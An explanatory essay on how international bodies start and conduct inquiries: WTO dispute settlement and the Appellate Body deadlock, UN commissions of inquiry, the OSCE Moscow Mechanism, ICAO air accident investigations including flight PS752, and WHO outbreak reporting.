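Before 1995, members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty from which the WTO grew, decided by consensus whether to set up a panel and whether to adopt its report. The accused government took part in both decisions and could block either one. A reform in 1989 made panels almost automatic, but the losing government could still block adoption of the report until the WTO's rules took effect.

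The legal scholar Robert Hudec counted 207 complaints under GATT from 1948 to 1989, or about five a year. The WTO received an average of 37 a year in its first five years and 21 a year over its first thirty. Reverse consensus probably contributed to the increase, because a complainant could now count on a ruling. The WTO's larger membership and its coverage of new subjects, including services and intellectual property, also gave countries more to complain about.

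Under GATT, governments also sometimes used the dispute procedure even though the other side could block it. Some accused governments accepted panels and reports against them because they expected to need the system themselves. WTO complaints have fallen sharply since the 1990s, even though the reverse consensus rule has not changed. A guaranteed panel makes a complaint worthwhile more often, but a government still needs a dispute to bring and money for lawyers.

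### Who files and who stays out

Use of the panels is very uneven. *Litigating Rivalry* (Comerma, 2026) counts 327 complaints against four large powers from 1995 to September 2025, about half of all complaints to the WTO. The United States faced 165, the EU 98, China 53 and Russia 11. The United States and the EU also filed most of the complaints against China.

Many smaller members have never taken part in a dispute. According to official figures, developing countries launched a third of the cases from 1995 to 2005. But Abbott (2014), in *Are developing countries deterred from using the WTO dispute settlement system*, removed some richer members from that category and found that five countries had launched the vast majority of the remaining cases. Another eight brought the share to 90 per cent, and about 80 to 90 members had not participated in any dispute. In 2004, Bangladesh became the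 first least developed country to file a complaint, over Indian duties on batteries.

Large economies bring more disputes partly because they trade more. A country that sells many products in many markets runs into more barriers than one that exports coffee to a few buyers. Large economies also have more lawyers, more information about foreign rules and a more credible threat of retaliation. Comerma, reviewing research that includes Sattler and Bernauer (2011) and Rosendorff and Smith (2018), concludes that large, wealthy and experienced members are the most typical complainants. These countries have both more at stake and better lawyers, so it is hard to say how much each matters.

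Cheaper legal help does seem to make a difference. The Advisory Centre on WTO Law, which assists developing countries, has worked on 74 disputes, about a fifth of all disputes since it opened, according to its report for 2025. Some of its clients would presumably have filed complaints without its help, and others were defending themselves, so the figure does not show how many extra complaints the centre made possible.

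Davis and Bermeo (2009), whose work Comerma also reviews, studied disputes from 1975 to 2003 and found that a developing country was more likely to file if it had already been in a dispute, as complainant or defendant. They argue that the first case takes the most work because officials have to learn the procedure and find out which evidence panels accept. Past complainants may also file again simply because they have other trade grievances, but that doesn't as easily explain why past defendants are more likely to file.

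Only governments can file disputes, but exporters usually discover the trade barrier, lose money because of it and lobby for a complaint. According to Comerma's review, disputes are more likely when the affected businesses are concentrated enough to organise. One large aircraft maker can press its government more easily than thousands of farmers who each lose a little. Electoral politics also affects when governments file. In a study of American complaints from 1995 to 2014, which Comerma also reviews, Conconi and colleagues (2017) found that presidents were more likely to file in the year before they sought re-election. The complaints also tended to concern industries that mattered in swing states.

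A complaint often benefits countries that did nothing to bring it. A government that removes an illegal barrier after losing a case usually has to remove it for every member, but only the complainant bears the legal costs and diplomatic friction. Johns and Pelc (2018) describe how this tempts countries to wait for someone else to sue. In earlier work they found that members also join other countries' disputes as third parties much less often than their trade interests would predict. Because members wait for each other, a violation that hurts many countries slightly is less likely to lead to a complaint than one that hurts a single country badly.

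### Settlements and cases nobody brings

Many complaints end or stall at the consultation stage. Of the 38 filed in 2018, 24 had led to a panel by the end of the year, according to the WTO chapter *Dispute settlement* (2019). Seven of the ten filed in 2024 were still in consultations that December. Some consultations produce a settlement and others stall, often without anyone formally closing the case.

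Comerma classed just under half of the complaints against the four powers as resolved. These include agreed solutions, cases in which the loser reported that it had complied, and withdrawn complaints, some of which the complainant may have dropped because it expected to lose. The category is therefore broader than early settlement. Kucik (2019), which she cites, found that earlier rulings made early settlement in later disputes considerably more likely. Once panels have interpreted a rule, both sides can better predict who would win and have less reason to litigate, so panels can help resolve disputes they never hear.

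Members also have a cheaper and much less confrontational alternative to a panel. They can raise a "trade concern" in a WTO committee and question the other government in front of the other members, which requires no lawyers. Between 1995 and May 2026, they raised 241 trade concerns in the Council for Trade in Goods and reported 35 per cent of them as fully or partly resolved, according to the WTO's *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns* (2026).

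The number of suspected violations is as hard to establish here as for weapons treaties, but it must be much larger than the number of complaints. The WTO counted 169 new restrictions on trade in goods between October 2023 and October 2024, affecting $888 billion of trade. Members filed ten complaints in 2024. Many of the restrictions were probably legal, so these figures do not show how often members file complaints about suspected violations. But Comerma reasonably describes complaints as selective enforcement, since governments choose the cases that seem worth the effort.

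### An appeal to nobody

The most damaging failure is in the appeals process. The Appellate Body is a standing court of seven members, three of whom hear each case. Reverse consensus applies to creating panels, adopting reports and authorizing retaliation, but the drafters left appointments to the Appellate Body subject to ordinary consensus. A government can therefore block the appointment of the judges who would hear an appeal, even though it cannot block a ruling against it.

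The United States began blocking the appointment of appeal judges in earnest in 2017. It complained that the judges had gone beyond the WTO agreements and created new obligations, and it has identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. By 11 December 2019 only one judge remained, too few to hear a new case, and that judge's term ended in 2020. On 24 November 2026 Colombia proposed filling the vacancies on behalf of 132 WTO members. The WTO recorded this as the group's 102nd such proposal, and the United States again refused. Third World Network has reported that the United States also doubts that a reformed dispute system could work.

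Governments can still appeal panel reports, even though the Appellate Body has no members to hear them. Under WTO rules, the Dispute Settlement Body cannot consider a report for adoption until any appeal is complete. The appeal therefore stays pending, the report has no binding effect, and the complainant cannot get permission to retaliate. Trade lawyers call this an appeal "into the void". It lets the losing government block a report, as it could under GATT.

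Indonesia used this power against the EU in 2022. A panel circulated its report on Indonesia's raw material export restrictions to members on 30 November, and Indonesia appealed eight days later. By the end of 2024, 31 disputes were waiting for an appeal to be heard.

The EU criticises such appeals but has made one too. In November 2025 it appealed against a panel report on its duties on Indonesian steel. The EU said the panel had made serious legal errors on subsidies, and promised to explain them in more detail "when an appeal instance becomes available". It said it had repeatedly asked Indonesia to accept an alternative form of appeal, Third World Network reported. By accepting, Indonesia would have risked its victory before the panel in exchange for a ruling it could enforce.

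A group of members set up the alternative, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, in 2020. Its participants agree in advance to send appeals in disputes with each other to binding arbitration. Three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten hear each appeal. Because the arrangement uses an existing WTO rule on arbitration, the full membership does not have to adopt an award, and the winner can still seek permission to retaliate.

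The arrangement had 62 members when Cambodia joined in September 2026, and they accounted for 60.4 per cent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). They include the EU and its member states, China, Japan, Britain and Brazil. The United States has stayed out, so a complainant against it still depends on the United States choosing not to appeal. Even between participants, a binding award does not ensure compliance. In the first case under the arrangement, arbitrators ruled in December 2022 on Colombian duties on frozen fries from the EU. In 2024 the EU began a new proceeding over whether Colombia had complied.

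The collapse of the court probably reduced filing, but the yearly figures can exaggerate its effect. Complaints fell from 38 in 2018 to five in 2020. However, 2018 was exceptional, with many cases about American tariffs, and 2020 was the first year of the pandemic. New complaints had also been falling for much longer, from 50 in 1997 to 17 in 2017, according to *Busier than ever* (Pauwelyn and Zhang, 2018). The paper explains that panels were crowded in early 2018 despite this decline because cases remained pending for longer.

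A fairer baseline is 2005 to 2017, when members filed about 16 complaints a year. From 2020 to 2024 they filed fewer than eight a year. That is still a large fall, and the most obvious reason is the loss of guaranteed binding rulings. But governments did not stop filing. A complaint can still lead to a settlement, and a published finding that a tariff is illegal has some value in negotiations even if the loser appeals. Brazil is pursuing its case against the United States even though it has no guarantee of an enforceable result.

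### Expert groups without work

The WTO's agreements also provide two ways to obtain expert findings, and members and panels have ignored both. One is the Permanent Group of Experts, five specialists in subsidies. A panel can ask them whether a measure is a prohibited subsidy, such as a payment that depends on exports, and a government can ask for a confidential opinion on one of its own subsidies. *Permanent Group of Experts under the SCM Agreement*, a 2009 study, found that nobody had ever consulted the group, although members had taken its elections seriously since 1996 and often mentioned it as an example when they discussed new advisory bodies.

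Panels may avoid consulting the group because they must accept its conclusion without changing it, which would give away the main decision in the case. Panellists also consider themselves qualified to answer the question, which is more legal than technical because it usually concerns what "depends on exports" means. A government that suspects its own subsidy is illegal has little reason to ask the group for a confidential opinion confirming it.

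The other device is the expert review group, which a panel can set up to write a joint report on a scientific or technical question. Panels have preferred to consult scientists individually, for example in disputes over hormones in beef, asbestos and genetically modified crops. The Appellate Body confirmed in the beef hormone case in 1998 that they were free to do so. Panels can then choose people with different specialities, question each of them and hear where they disagree, whereas a group has to agree on a text first. Fear of losing control cannot explain why panels avoid review groups, because a group's advice does not bind them.

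## UN commissions of inquiry and the OSCE Moscow Mechanism

Killings and torture are harder to investigate than a published tariff because the government responsible usually controls the site, the records and many of the witnesses. United Nations bodies have still opened dozens of inquiries into such abuses without the accused government's agreement. Since 2022, states have also regularly used the Moscow Mechanism of the OSCE, the regional security body that requested the Luhansk mission. Under this mechanism, ten OSCE members can start an investigation of another member, and that member cannot stop it.

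### Counting the UN's inquiries

Braverman counts 79 UN mandates since 1963. The Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states that the General Assembly elects, issued 36 of them, an average of almost two a year since it was created in 2006. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) issued 13, the Secretary-General ten, the Security Council eight, the Human Rights Council's predecessor seven and the General Assembly five.

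The five governments that expressly consented were Burundi (1993), Togo and Ivory Coast (2000), Colombia (2002) and Timor-Leste (2006). The true number is probably a little higher, because South Vietnam had invited the 1963 mission.

Braverman relies on a list published by the United Nations Office at Geneva Library. It has 99 entries up to 2024, but the compilers sometimes added a new entry when an inquiry issued another report or was extended, so Venezuela has six entries and Syria has five. Without the repeats, there are about 83 inquiries: five from before 1990, 13 from the 1990s, 23 from the 2000s, 32 from the 2010s and ten from 2020 to 2024. This total is slightly higher than Braverman's count, possibly because the list includes borderline cases, such as projects that catalogued abuses from past wars. In 2025 the Human Rights Council created further inquiries on eastern Congo and Afghanistan,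 which brings the total to about 85.

### A majority vote

These inquiries are ad hoc, but a permanent body creates each one, so the governments that want one do not have to negotiate with the accused state. In the Human Rights Council, they draft a resolution that names the country, the period and the investigators' tasks. It passes if more members vote for it than against it, and no member has a veto. The Council's president then appoints the investigators, usually three, and OHCHR provides their staff.

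The UN Charter expressly gives only the Security Council the power to investigate. The Human Rights Council bases its commissions of inquiry on its founding resolution, which requires it to "respond promptly to human rights emergencies". States generally accept this basis as sufficient, according to the International Peace Institute (2017).

The Human Rights Council created its commission on Ukraine on 4 March 2022, eight days after Russia's full-scale invasion. Thirty-two members voted in favour, 13 abstained, and only Russia and Eritrea voted against. Russia could have vetoed the same proposal in the Security Council.

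A majority can also refuse an inquiry or end one, so a government with enough support can still avoid investigation. In October 2021 the Human Rights Council voted by 21 to 18 not to extend its investigation of the war in Yemen. A year later it voted by 19 to 17 against even holding a debate on China's treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

Money is another constraint. During a UN cash crisis in 2025, the Human Rights Council's investigative bodies had on average half their planned staff, according to GCHRAGD's *Implications of the UN Liquidity and Budgetary Crisis* (2025). The UN human rights chief told members that, for the second year running, OHCHR could not complete on time everything the Council had asked of it (Forum Menschenrechte, *FMR Bericht zur 59. Tagung des UN MRR*, 2025).

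### Investigating from outside

Investigators who cannot enter a country usually begin by interviewing people who have left it. In 2005 OHCHR sent a team to Kyrgyzstan to investigate killings in Andijan, across the border in Uzbekistan. In 2017 it sent another team to Bangladesh to interview Rohingya refugees from Myanmar. The commission on North Korea, which never entered the country, held public hearings in Seoul, Tokyo, London and Washington.

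Investigators can interview people who are still in the country by telephone or video, if that does not put them in danger. They can compare satellite images from different dates to find out when a village burned, and match the buildings in an online video to a map to find where someone filmed it. Benedek (2025), in *The Moscow Mechanism of the OSCE*, writes that investigators also use interviews and reports by human rights groups but have to check them against other sources.

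These methods work well for damage that is visible from above and for abuses with many surviving witnesses. They are less useful for establishing what happened in a particular cell or who gave an order, unless an insider defects or documents leak. Refugees are also an unrepresentative sample, because they are those who managed to escape.

Investigators allow for these limits partly by using a lower standard of proof than criminal courts do. The OSCE's experts on Ukraine, for example, asked whether there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that a violation had occurred, whereas a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

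### How ten states can start an OSCE mission

The OSCE normally decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The Moscow Mechanism is an exception, and all the members accepted it at a conference in Moscow in 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up. The conference declared that human rights commitments were "matters of direct and legitimate concern" to every member, according to the OSCE's *Additional Ministerial Meeting held in Moscow*.

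A state can invite experts to examine a problem on its own territory, either on its own initiative or at other states' request. If it refuses such a request, the state that asked can send a mission anyway with the support of five others. A faster route, which requires no earlier request, is available when one state declares that "a particularly serious threat" to human rights commitments exists in another member and at least nine others support it. No OSCE official or committee has to approve the mission.

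The ten states choose a rapporteur, an investigator who will write the report, from a standing list of experts. The accused state then has six days to appoint a second, and those two should agree on a third. If the accused state boycotts the procedure and appoints nobody, the first rapporteur works alone and the state has no say in who investigates it.

The report is due within two weeks of the last appointment. The accused state then has two weeks to comment before the report goes to a weekly meeting of the Permanent Council. The members discuss the report but do not have to adopt it, so the accused state cannot suppress it. The OSCE normally publishes it right after the meeting. At the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, by contrast, an accused state can prevent publication.

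Each member may put up to six experts on the list. *A New Era for the OSCE Moscow Mechanism* (Bílková and Šteinerte, 2025) reports that by January 2025 only 19 members had done so, and the list had 84 names. The rules require no particular qualifications, but in a mission without an invitation, the rapporteurs may not be citizens of the accused state or of the states that requested the mission. The requesting states pay for travel and translation. The OSCE's human rights office in Warsaw (ODIHR) handles the logistics but does not help with the research.

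### Nine uses in thirty years, then nine in five

ODIHR's *Human dimension mechanism* lists 17 uses up to January 2026, and a request in May 2026 made it 18.

| Year | Uses | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 2 | Atrocities in Croatia and Bosnia; Estonia's laws |
| 1993 | 2 | Minority rights in Moldova; abuses in Serbia and Montenegro |
| 1999 | 1 | NATO's military operation in Yugoslavia |
| 2002 | 1 | Turkmenistan's investigation of an attack on its president |
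| 2011 | 1 | Belarus after a presidential election |
| 2018 | 1 | Abuses in Chechnya, Russia |
| 2020 | 1 | Belarus after another presidential election |
| 2022 | 3 | The war in Ukraine (twice); repression in Russia |
| 2023 | 2 | Repression in Belarus; deported Ukrainian children |
| 2024 | 1 | Ukrainian civilians in Russian detention |
| 2025 | 1 | Ukrainian prisoners of war |
| 2026 | 2 | Georgia; indoctrination of Ukrainian children |

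The 1999 entry is doubtful. Russia made that request, but Benedek could not find a report, and some sources classify the request as one for information under an older procedure, the Vienna Mechanism.

Ten states could already start a mission in the 1990s, so the rule alone cannot explain the increase. The war gave governments far more to investigate. It also left the OSCE with few other ways to respond, because Russia refused to extend the organisation's field missions in Ukraine and members could not agree on a budget. The Security and Human Rights Monitor describes the Moscow Mechanism as a way around this paralysis.

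Six of the nine missions since 2022 went ahead at Ukraine's invitation, so they did not need the ten-state route. They mainly examined Russia's conduct, but Ukraine could invite the experts without Russia's consent because the events concerned Ukrainian territory. The other three missions, on Russia, Belarus and Georgia, proceeded without an invitation.

### A mission from request to report

On 14 May 2026, 41 states asked ODIHR to find out whether Ukraine would invite a mission to examine Russia's "militarization and indoctrination" of Ukrainian children. Ukraine agreed and chose three experts from the list, who describe the process in their report (Ascensio, Šteinerte and Wolff (2026), in *Report on Violations and Abuses*). The mission formally began on 1 June, and the next day the experts asked Ukraine and Russia for help. Ukraine answered on 5 June, but Russia did not reply.

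The experts visited Ukraine and met officials on 8 June, according to the Mission of the President of Ukraine in Crimea (2026). ODIHR had set up a mailbox for evidence and asked for submissions by 19 June. The experts delivered their report on 22 June, three weeks after they started. They presented it to the Permanent Council on 9 July, eight weeks after the request (ODIHR, *Experts present Moscow Mechanism report on Ukrainian children to OSCE Permanent Council*, 2026).

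Russia's silence hindered this inquiry less than it might have hindered another, because much of the evidence was in published Russian laws, school standards and ministry orders. For example, a compulsory subject for older pupils had included weapons handling and drone use since September 2024. The experts concluded that Russia had built a deliberate system that might amount to persecution, a crime against humanity. Their figure of 20,610 deported or forcibly transferred children is harder to assess, because it comes from Ukrainian official records and Russia supplied nothing to compare it with.

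### Who gets investigated

The most common criticism of both systems is that politics determines whom they investigate. Ten of the roughly 83 inquiries on the UN list concern Israel and the Palestinian territories, more than any other situation. None concerns events on the territory of a permanent member of the Security Council. The count somewhat exaggerates the attention to Israel, because the UN set up new bodies for successive wars in Gaza but has kept extending a single commission on Syria since 2011. Still, the vote on Xinjiang supports the view that powerful states are harder to investigate.

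The OSCE's record is just as lopsided. Since 2000, every mission without an invitation has examined Turkmenistan, Belarus, Russia or Georgia. Any ten members can start one, but Russia would struggle to find nine partners, which Western governments can do easily. Governments can also write requests that assume what the experts are supposed to establish. The first two missions on Ukraine in 2022 could examine violations by either side, while later ones had instructions to examine only Russia's.

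Georgia made the criticism forcefully after 23 states requested a mission on its human rights record in January 2026. Its representative accused the rapporteur, Patrycja Grzebyk, of "selective interpretations" and political bias (Interpressnews, *Aleksandre Maisuradze*). A senior Georgian member of parliament pointed out that 34 of the 57 members, including the United States, had not supported the request (Geotimes, 2026). But Georgia also cooperated with the mission. On 11 February Grzebyk asked to visit, the government agreed two days later, and she met officials and opposition politicians in Tbilisi the following week (1TV, *OSCE releases report on Georgia under Moscow Mechanism*, 2026). In May, Georgia joined the request for the mission on Ukrainian children. Its cooperation and its support for another mission make it hard for Georgia to argue that the procedure itself is illegitimate,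 although it may still have fair objections to particular findings.

A biased choice of targets does not make the findings false. Good evidence of torture in Belarus is still good evidence even if there is no inquiry elsewhere. But the bias leaves victims in well-connected countries without an investigation and gives accused governments an excuse to ignore a report.

### Missing evidence and legal labels

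Short deadlines make the lack of access worse. The first experts on Ukraine delivered their report in early April 2022, as evidence of killings in Bucha was emerging. Benedek, one of the three, says they had no time to investigate the killings in any depth, which is why the same states asked for a second mission. He also notes that the reports are the only record of the evidence, and that there are no rules on protecting witnesses or preserving material. Prosecutors may therefore have to collect much of it again. Some UN inquiries now try to avoid this. The Human Rights Council's 2024 mandate for its experts on Belarus, for example, includes preserving evidence for criminal and other proceedings (United Nations Office at Geneva Library).

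The best defence of these inquiries is that the accused state is usually responsible for the gaps in their evidence. If investigators could report only after full access, a government could end any inquiry by refusing them entry. In 1993, Yugoslavia's refusal to cooperate stopped the OSCE mission on Serbia and Montenegro from doing its work. Rapporteurs later produced substantial reports on Turkmenistan (2003) and Belarus (2011) without either government's help. Non-cooperation still deprives investigators of evidence, but it now rarely stops them. Russia and Belarus have dismissed the Moscow Mechanism as outdated, but further missions have gone ahead.

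Critics also object that investigators mix facts with legal judgments, and Braverman summarises several versions of this criticism. The legal scholar Frédéric Mégret warns that a report that declares someone in breach of the law looks like a verdict without a trial. Shiri Krebs argues that terms such as "war crimes" provoke emotional reactions and make readers see a report as less fair. Daphné Richemond-Barak objects that the Human Rights Council has no authority to apply the laws of war. Philip Alston and two colleagues reply that the Council and its predecessor have long applied them in practice.

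The governments that request these inquiries often ask for a legal assessment, so investigators can hardly leave it out. But they could separate it more clearly from the factual findings, so that readers who reject the legal conclusions can still use the evidence. This would not satisfy an accused government that also disputes the facts.

### What the reports have led to

Some inquiries have had major consequences. In 1993 an OSCE mission proposed a war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, and Benedek credits it with contributing to the Security Council's decision to create one. In early 2005 a UN commission on Darfur recommended that the Security Council refer the case to the International Criminal Court, and the Council did so that March. The commission on North Korea made the same recommendation in 2014, but the Security Council never acted on it. The Human Rights Council can open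 an inquiry without the permanent members' permission, but some of the strongest responses to its findings require their agreement.

The OSCE has a similar problem because joint action on a report requires consensus, so the accused state can block the follow-up even though it could not block the investigation. Other governments have sometimes acted outside the organisation. After the 2020 report on Belarus, 19 states backed a new platform through which human rights groups collect and preserve evidence of serious crimes there. Bílková and Šteinerte, who both served on missions to Ukraine, argue that the recent cases have shown the mechanism's "full potential". They point out that UN investigators have referred to the reports. This shows that other investigators find the reports useful, but it is weak evidence that they influence the accused governments.

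The two missions on Ukrainian children allow a more direct test. The International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for President Vladimir Putin and his children's commissioner over the deportations before states requested the first mission in March 2023, so the mission did not lead to the warrants. Its experts recommended that Russia create a procedure to restore the identities of deported children. Three years later, Ascensio and his colleagues found that Russia had not done so and was still obstructing the children's return to their families.

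## Who starts an inquiry into an air accident, a disease outbreak or a cyber incident

A human rights inquiry starts only if enough governments vote for it or sign a request, whereas an air accident automatically triggers an investigation. Under the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which governments signed in Chicago in 1944, the state where an aircraft crashes must investigate, even if no one asks it to. This trigger works so well that the main problem in aviation is now getting governments to finish investigations and publish the results.

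Governments must also tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about dangerous outbreaks, and the WHO can question a government that has not done so. The United States set up a review board for cyberattacks in 2022 that relied mostly on officials to choose its cases. The board completed three reviews before a new administration dismissed its members.

### What counts as an air accident

The detailed rules are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, first adopted them in 1951. The current edition, ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), defines an accident by its results. An accident has happened if, after the first person boards for a flight and before the last one leaves, the aircraft kills or seriously injures someone, suffers structural damage that would normally need major repair,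 or goes missing.

The definition leaves officials little room for interpretation. A broken leg is a serious injury, but a simple fracture of a finger is not. Damage limited to a single engine does not count, nor do injuries inflicted by other people, but a shootdown does because it destroys the aircraft.

The duty extends to some near misses, which Annex 13 calls serious incidents. These are events with a high probability of an accident, and according to ICAO they differ from accidents "only in the result". A state must investigate a serious incident if the aircraft's maximum weight is over 2,250 kilograms, as every airliner's is. Since 26 November 2026, the rules have also covered some remotely piloted aircraft.

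A state may depart from parts of Annex 13 if it tells ICAO, but it cannot opt out of Article 26 of the convention itself. When a foreign aircraft has an accident involving death or serious injury, Article 26 requires the state to hold an inquiry, admit observers from the country that registered the aircraft and send that country the findings.

### Who takes part and what they can see

The investigating state must quickly notify the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft. Each can appoint an accredited representative, who has the right to visit the scene, examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses, see all relevant evidence and join the discussions about causes. These countries often know the aircraft best, and their presence makes it harder for the investigating state to hide a finding, but some of them may want to protect an airline or a manufacturer.

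A country whose citizens died has fewer rights. It can send an expert to the scene, but the expert sees only updates on the investigation's progress and factual information that the investigating state has approved for release. ICAO itself does not normally take part, according to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*.

If the country where the accident happened does not investigate, the country of registration can ask to take over, followed in order by the countries of the operator, designer and manufacturer. If the request gets no reply within 30 days, that counts as permission. However, the country that takes over does not automatically get access to the site or the wreckage.

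Under Annex 13, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, and the investigation must be separate from any proceedings that assign blame or liability. Each state must have an investigation authority independent of its aviation regulator. Investigators must have access to the evidence without delay, and the investigating state must arrange a prompt read-out of the flight recorders, which store flight data and cockpit sound.

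The investigators send the other participating states a draft report and normally allow 30 days for comments. If they reject a technical objection, the state that made it can have it attached to the final report. The investigating state must publish the report as soon as possible and, "if possible", within twelve months. If it misses that target, it must publish a progress statement on every anniversary of the accident. Governments that receive safety recommendations have 90 days to explain what they will do, but they may refuse to act.

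### Investigations without reports

Airline accidents are hard to hide, so researchers can compare the number of accidents with the number of reports, which they can rarely do for violations of weapons treaties. The International Air Transport Association (IATA, 2023), the airlines' trade body, found that only 96 of 214 investigations from 2018 to 2022 met the Chicago Convention's requirements, and that states published just 31 reports within a year. This count was slightly unfair to states, because some of the accidents were less than a year old when IATA released it. IATA's *Closing the Investigation Gap* (2026), which included fewer recent accidents, still found that only 63 per cent of 203 accidents from 2019 to 2023 had completed reports, leaving about 75 without one.

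The figure is lower when serious incidents and unscheduled flights are included. The *Joint Position Paper* from IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers, cites a Flight Safety Foundation count that includes both. States had completed reports on 160 (36 per cent) of the 448 events from 2018 to 2022 that required one. None of these figures shows how many reports will never appear, because a late report cannot be told apart from an abandoned one unless it is published.

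Lack of money and skill probably explains more of the gap than secrecy does. BusinessDay reports that IATA found a completion rate of 19 per cent in Africa. *The Safety Paradox* (Searle, 2026) suggests that flying has become so safe that many states have lost the capacity to investigate. Airlines had one accident for every 268,703 flights in 2005 and one for every 760,000 in 2025. A country that has a major crash once in twenty years will struggle to keep a team of specialists ready.

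Independence is also a problem. IATA says that many investigation authorities in Asia and the Pacific are still part of transport ministries or civil aviation authorities, whose own mistakes may have contributed to an accident. Fewer than 10 per cent of investigations meet the rules on progress statements. These statements need far less work than a final report, so lack of expertise is a weak excuse for not meeting the rules.

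### Flight PS752

On 8 January 2020 Iran's Revolutionary Guards fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines flight PS752 shortly after it left Tehran. All 176 people on board died, including 55 Canadian citizens. Hours earlier, Iran had launched missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defences were on alert for retaliation. Canada confronted Iran on 9 January with its conclusion that Iran had shot the aircraft down, according to Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752*. Iran admitted this two days later.

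Under Annex 13, Iran was responsible for the investigation because the aircraft had crashed there. Ukraine had registered and operated the aircraft and the United States had designed and built it, so both could appoint accredited representatives. Canada had only the rights of a country whose citizens had died in the crash.

Two Canadian investigators spent six days in Tehran and examined the wreckage of Flight PS752. Fox and Van Themsche (2021) acknowledge in *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* that Iran gave the investigators more access than the rules required. But Iran refused to make Canada a full participant, so the investigators could not listen to the cockpit recordings or examine the flight data directly. The read-out took place in Paris in July 2020, six months after the crash. Canada saw the draft report only because Ukraine asked for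 its technical help. According to the Prime Minister of Canada, Canada also accused Iran of bulldozing the crash site before investigators arrived.

In its final report, published in March 2021, Iran concluded that a missile unit had mistaken the airliner for a threat because the unit's radar was misaligned, and that the operator had fired without the required permission. Fox and Van Themsche, who led Canada's Transportation Safety Board and its air investigations, found this plausible but said Iran had provided no evidence for it. The report did not explain how the radar became misaligned, how well Iran had trained the operator or why communication with his commanders had failed. Iran's investigators argued that military activities were outside the scope of Annex 13. Canada disagreed, but had no power to open a parallel investigation.

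The automatic trigger worked in this case. Iran opened an investigation at once, admitted foreign experts and published a report that blamed its own forces for the deaths. But the rule that lets another country take over applies only when the responsible state does nothing, so even a narrow investigation makes that state harder to replace. Because Iran did investigate, it kept control of the evidence and could decide which questions to leave out.

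After a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, Ukraine delegated the investigation to the Netherlands, which had lost more citizens than any other country. The Dutch investigators identified the type of missile and also criticised Ukraine for leaving its airspace open. Delegating the investigation made the finding about the missile more credible, but Annex 13 did not require Ukraine to delegate it.

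Canada, Britain, Sweden and Ukraine have tried to hold Iran responsible through other procedures. In July 2023 they sued Iran at the International Court of Justice, claiming among other things that it had failed to investigate impartially, according to the families' group PS752 Justice. They also complained to ICAO's Council. Iran challenged the Council's jurisdiction, lost, and appealed to the court in April 2025 (International Court of Justice, 2025). In March 2026, six years after the crash, the four countries were still filing arguments about jurisdiction, Interfax-Ukraine (2026) reported.

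ICAO amended Annex 13 the same day, 27 March 2026. The amendment, which applies from November 2028, encourages a state with a conflict of interest to delegate the investigation or invite outside observers. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026), the draft put this advice in an attachment as voluntary guidance. The draft also made clear that a suspected attack does not excuse a state from finishing its investigation, because some states had stopped without issuing a final report. Investigators must have access to all evidence, rather than all "available" evidence as in the previous text. These changes would help an honest investigator whose military was withholding records, but a government in Iran's position could still investigate itself.

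### Outbreaks and unofficial reports

The WHO does not have to wait for the affected government to report a disease outbreak. The International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds nearly every country, also require governments to assess unusual health events on their territory. A government must notify the WHO within 24 hours if an event meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unexpected, it could spread abroad, or it could lead to limits on travel or trade. Governments must report even a single case of a few diseases, including smallpox and new types of human influenza.

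Until 2007, when the current regulations took effect, the duty covered only a short list of diseases and the WHO relied on governments to report them. Governments had good reason to stay silent because other countries often respond to an outbreak by stopping trade and tourism. China's concealment of the first SARS cases in 2002 and 2003 showed how much harm a delay could do and helped persuade countries to accept a stronger system.

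Under the current regulations, the WHO may use reports from doctors, journalists, websites or other governments. It then asks the affected country to verify them, and the country must give a first reply within 24 hours. The WHO also offers to help assess the outbreak. If the country refuses and the danger is great enough, the WHO may share what it knows with other governments. It cannot send investigators without the country's consent.

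The international response to COVID-19 began with this procedure. On 30 December 2019 health officials in Wuhan sent local hospitals internal notices about a pneumonia of unknown cause, and copies soon appeared online. The next day the city's health commission published a bulletin about 27 cases. The WHO's office in China found the bulletin on the commission's website, and WHO staff who monitor open sources noticed a post about the outbreak on ProMED, an alert service for disease specialists.

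The WHO asked China to verify the reports on 1 January 2020 and asked again on 2 January. Chinese officials replied on 3 January that they knew of 44 cases. On 5 January the WHO sent the details to other governments and published its first notice about the outbreak. An unofficial report had led to a worldwide alert within six days, and no government had needed to accuse China.

The next weeks showed the limits of verification. Chinese laboratories had decoded the virus's genome by about 3 January, but the sequence did not become public until 11 January. On 14 January the WHO repeated a preliminary Chinese finding that there was no clear evidence of transmission between people. Chinese experts reversed that finding on 20 January. A WHO team briefly visited Wuhan on 20 and 21 January, and on 30 January the WHO declared an international emergency.

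When Covid-19 emerged, the WHO could ask China questions but could not check the answers independently. It also needed China's goodwill to get any information, which made public criticism risky. An independent panel that reviewed the Covid-19 response for the WHO concluded in 2021 that the alert system was too slow. It recommended that the WHO have the power to publish outbreak information without a government's approval and to send investigators at short notice. Countries amended the International Health Regulations in 2024 but did not give the WHO a right of entry. In June 2025, the WHO's expert group on the origins of the virus was still waiting for data from the earliest Chinese patients.

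### Nuclear accidents

Governments have hardly ever formally invoked the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. They negotiated it after the Soviet Union took two days to acknowledge the explosion at Chernobyl, by which time a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. The convention requires a state to give immediate notice of an accident if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could affect another country's safety. Its most important test was in 2011, when Japan reported the Fukushima accident to the IAEA.

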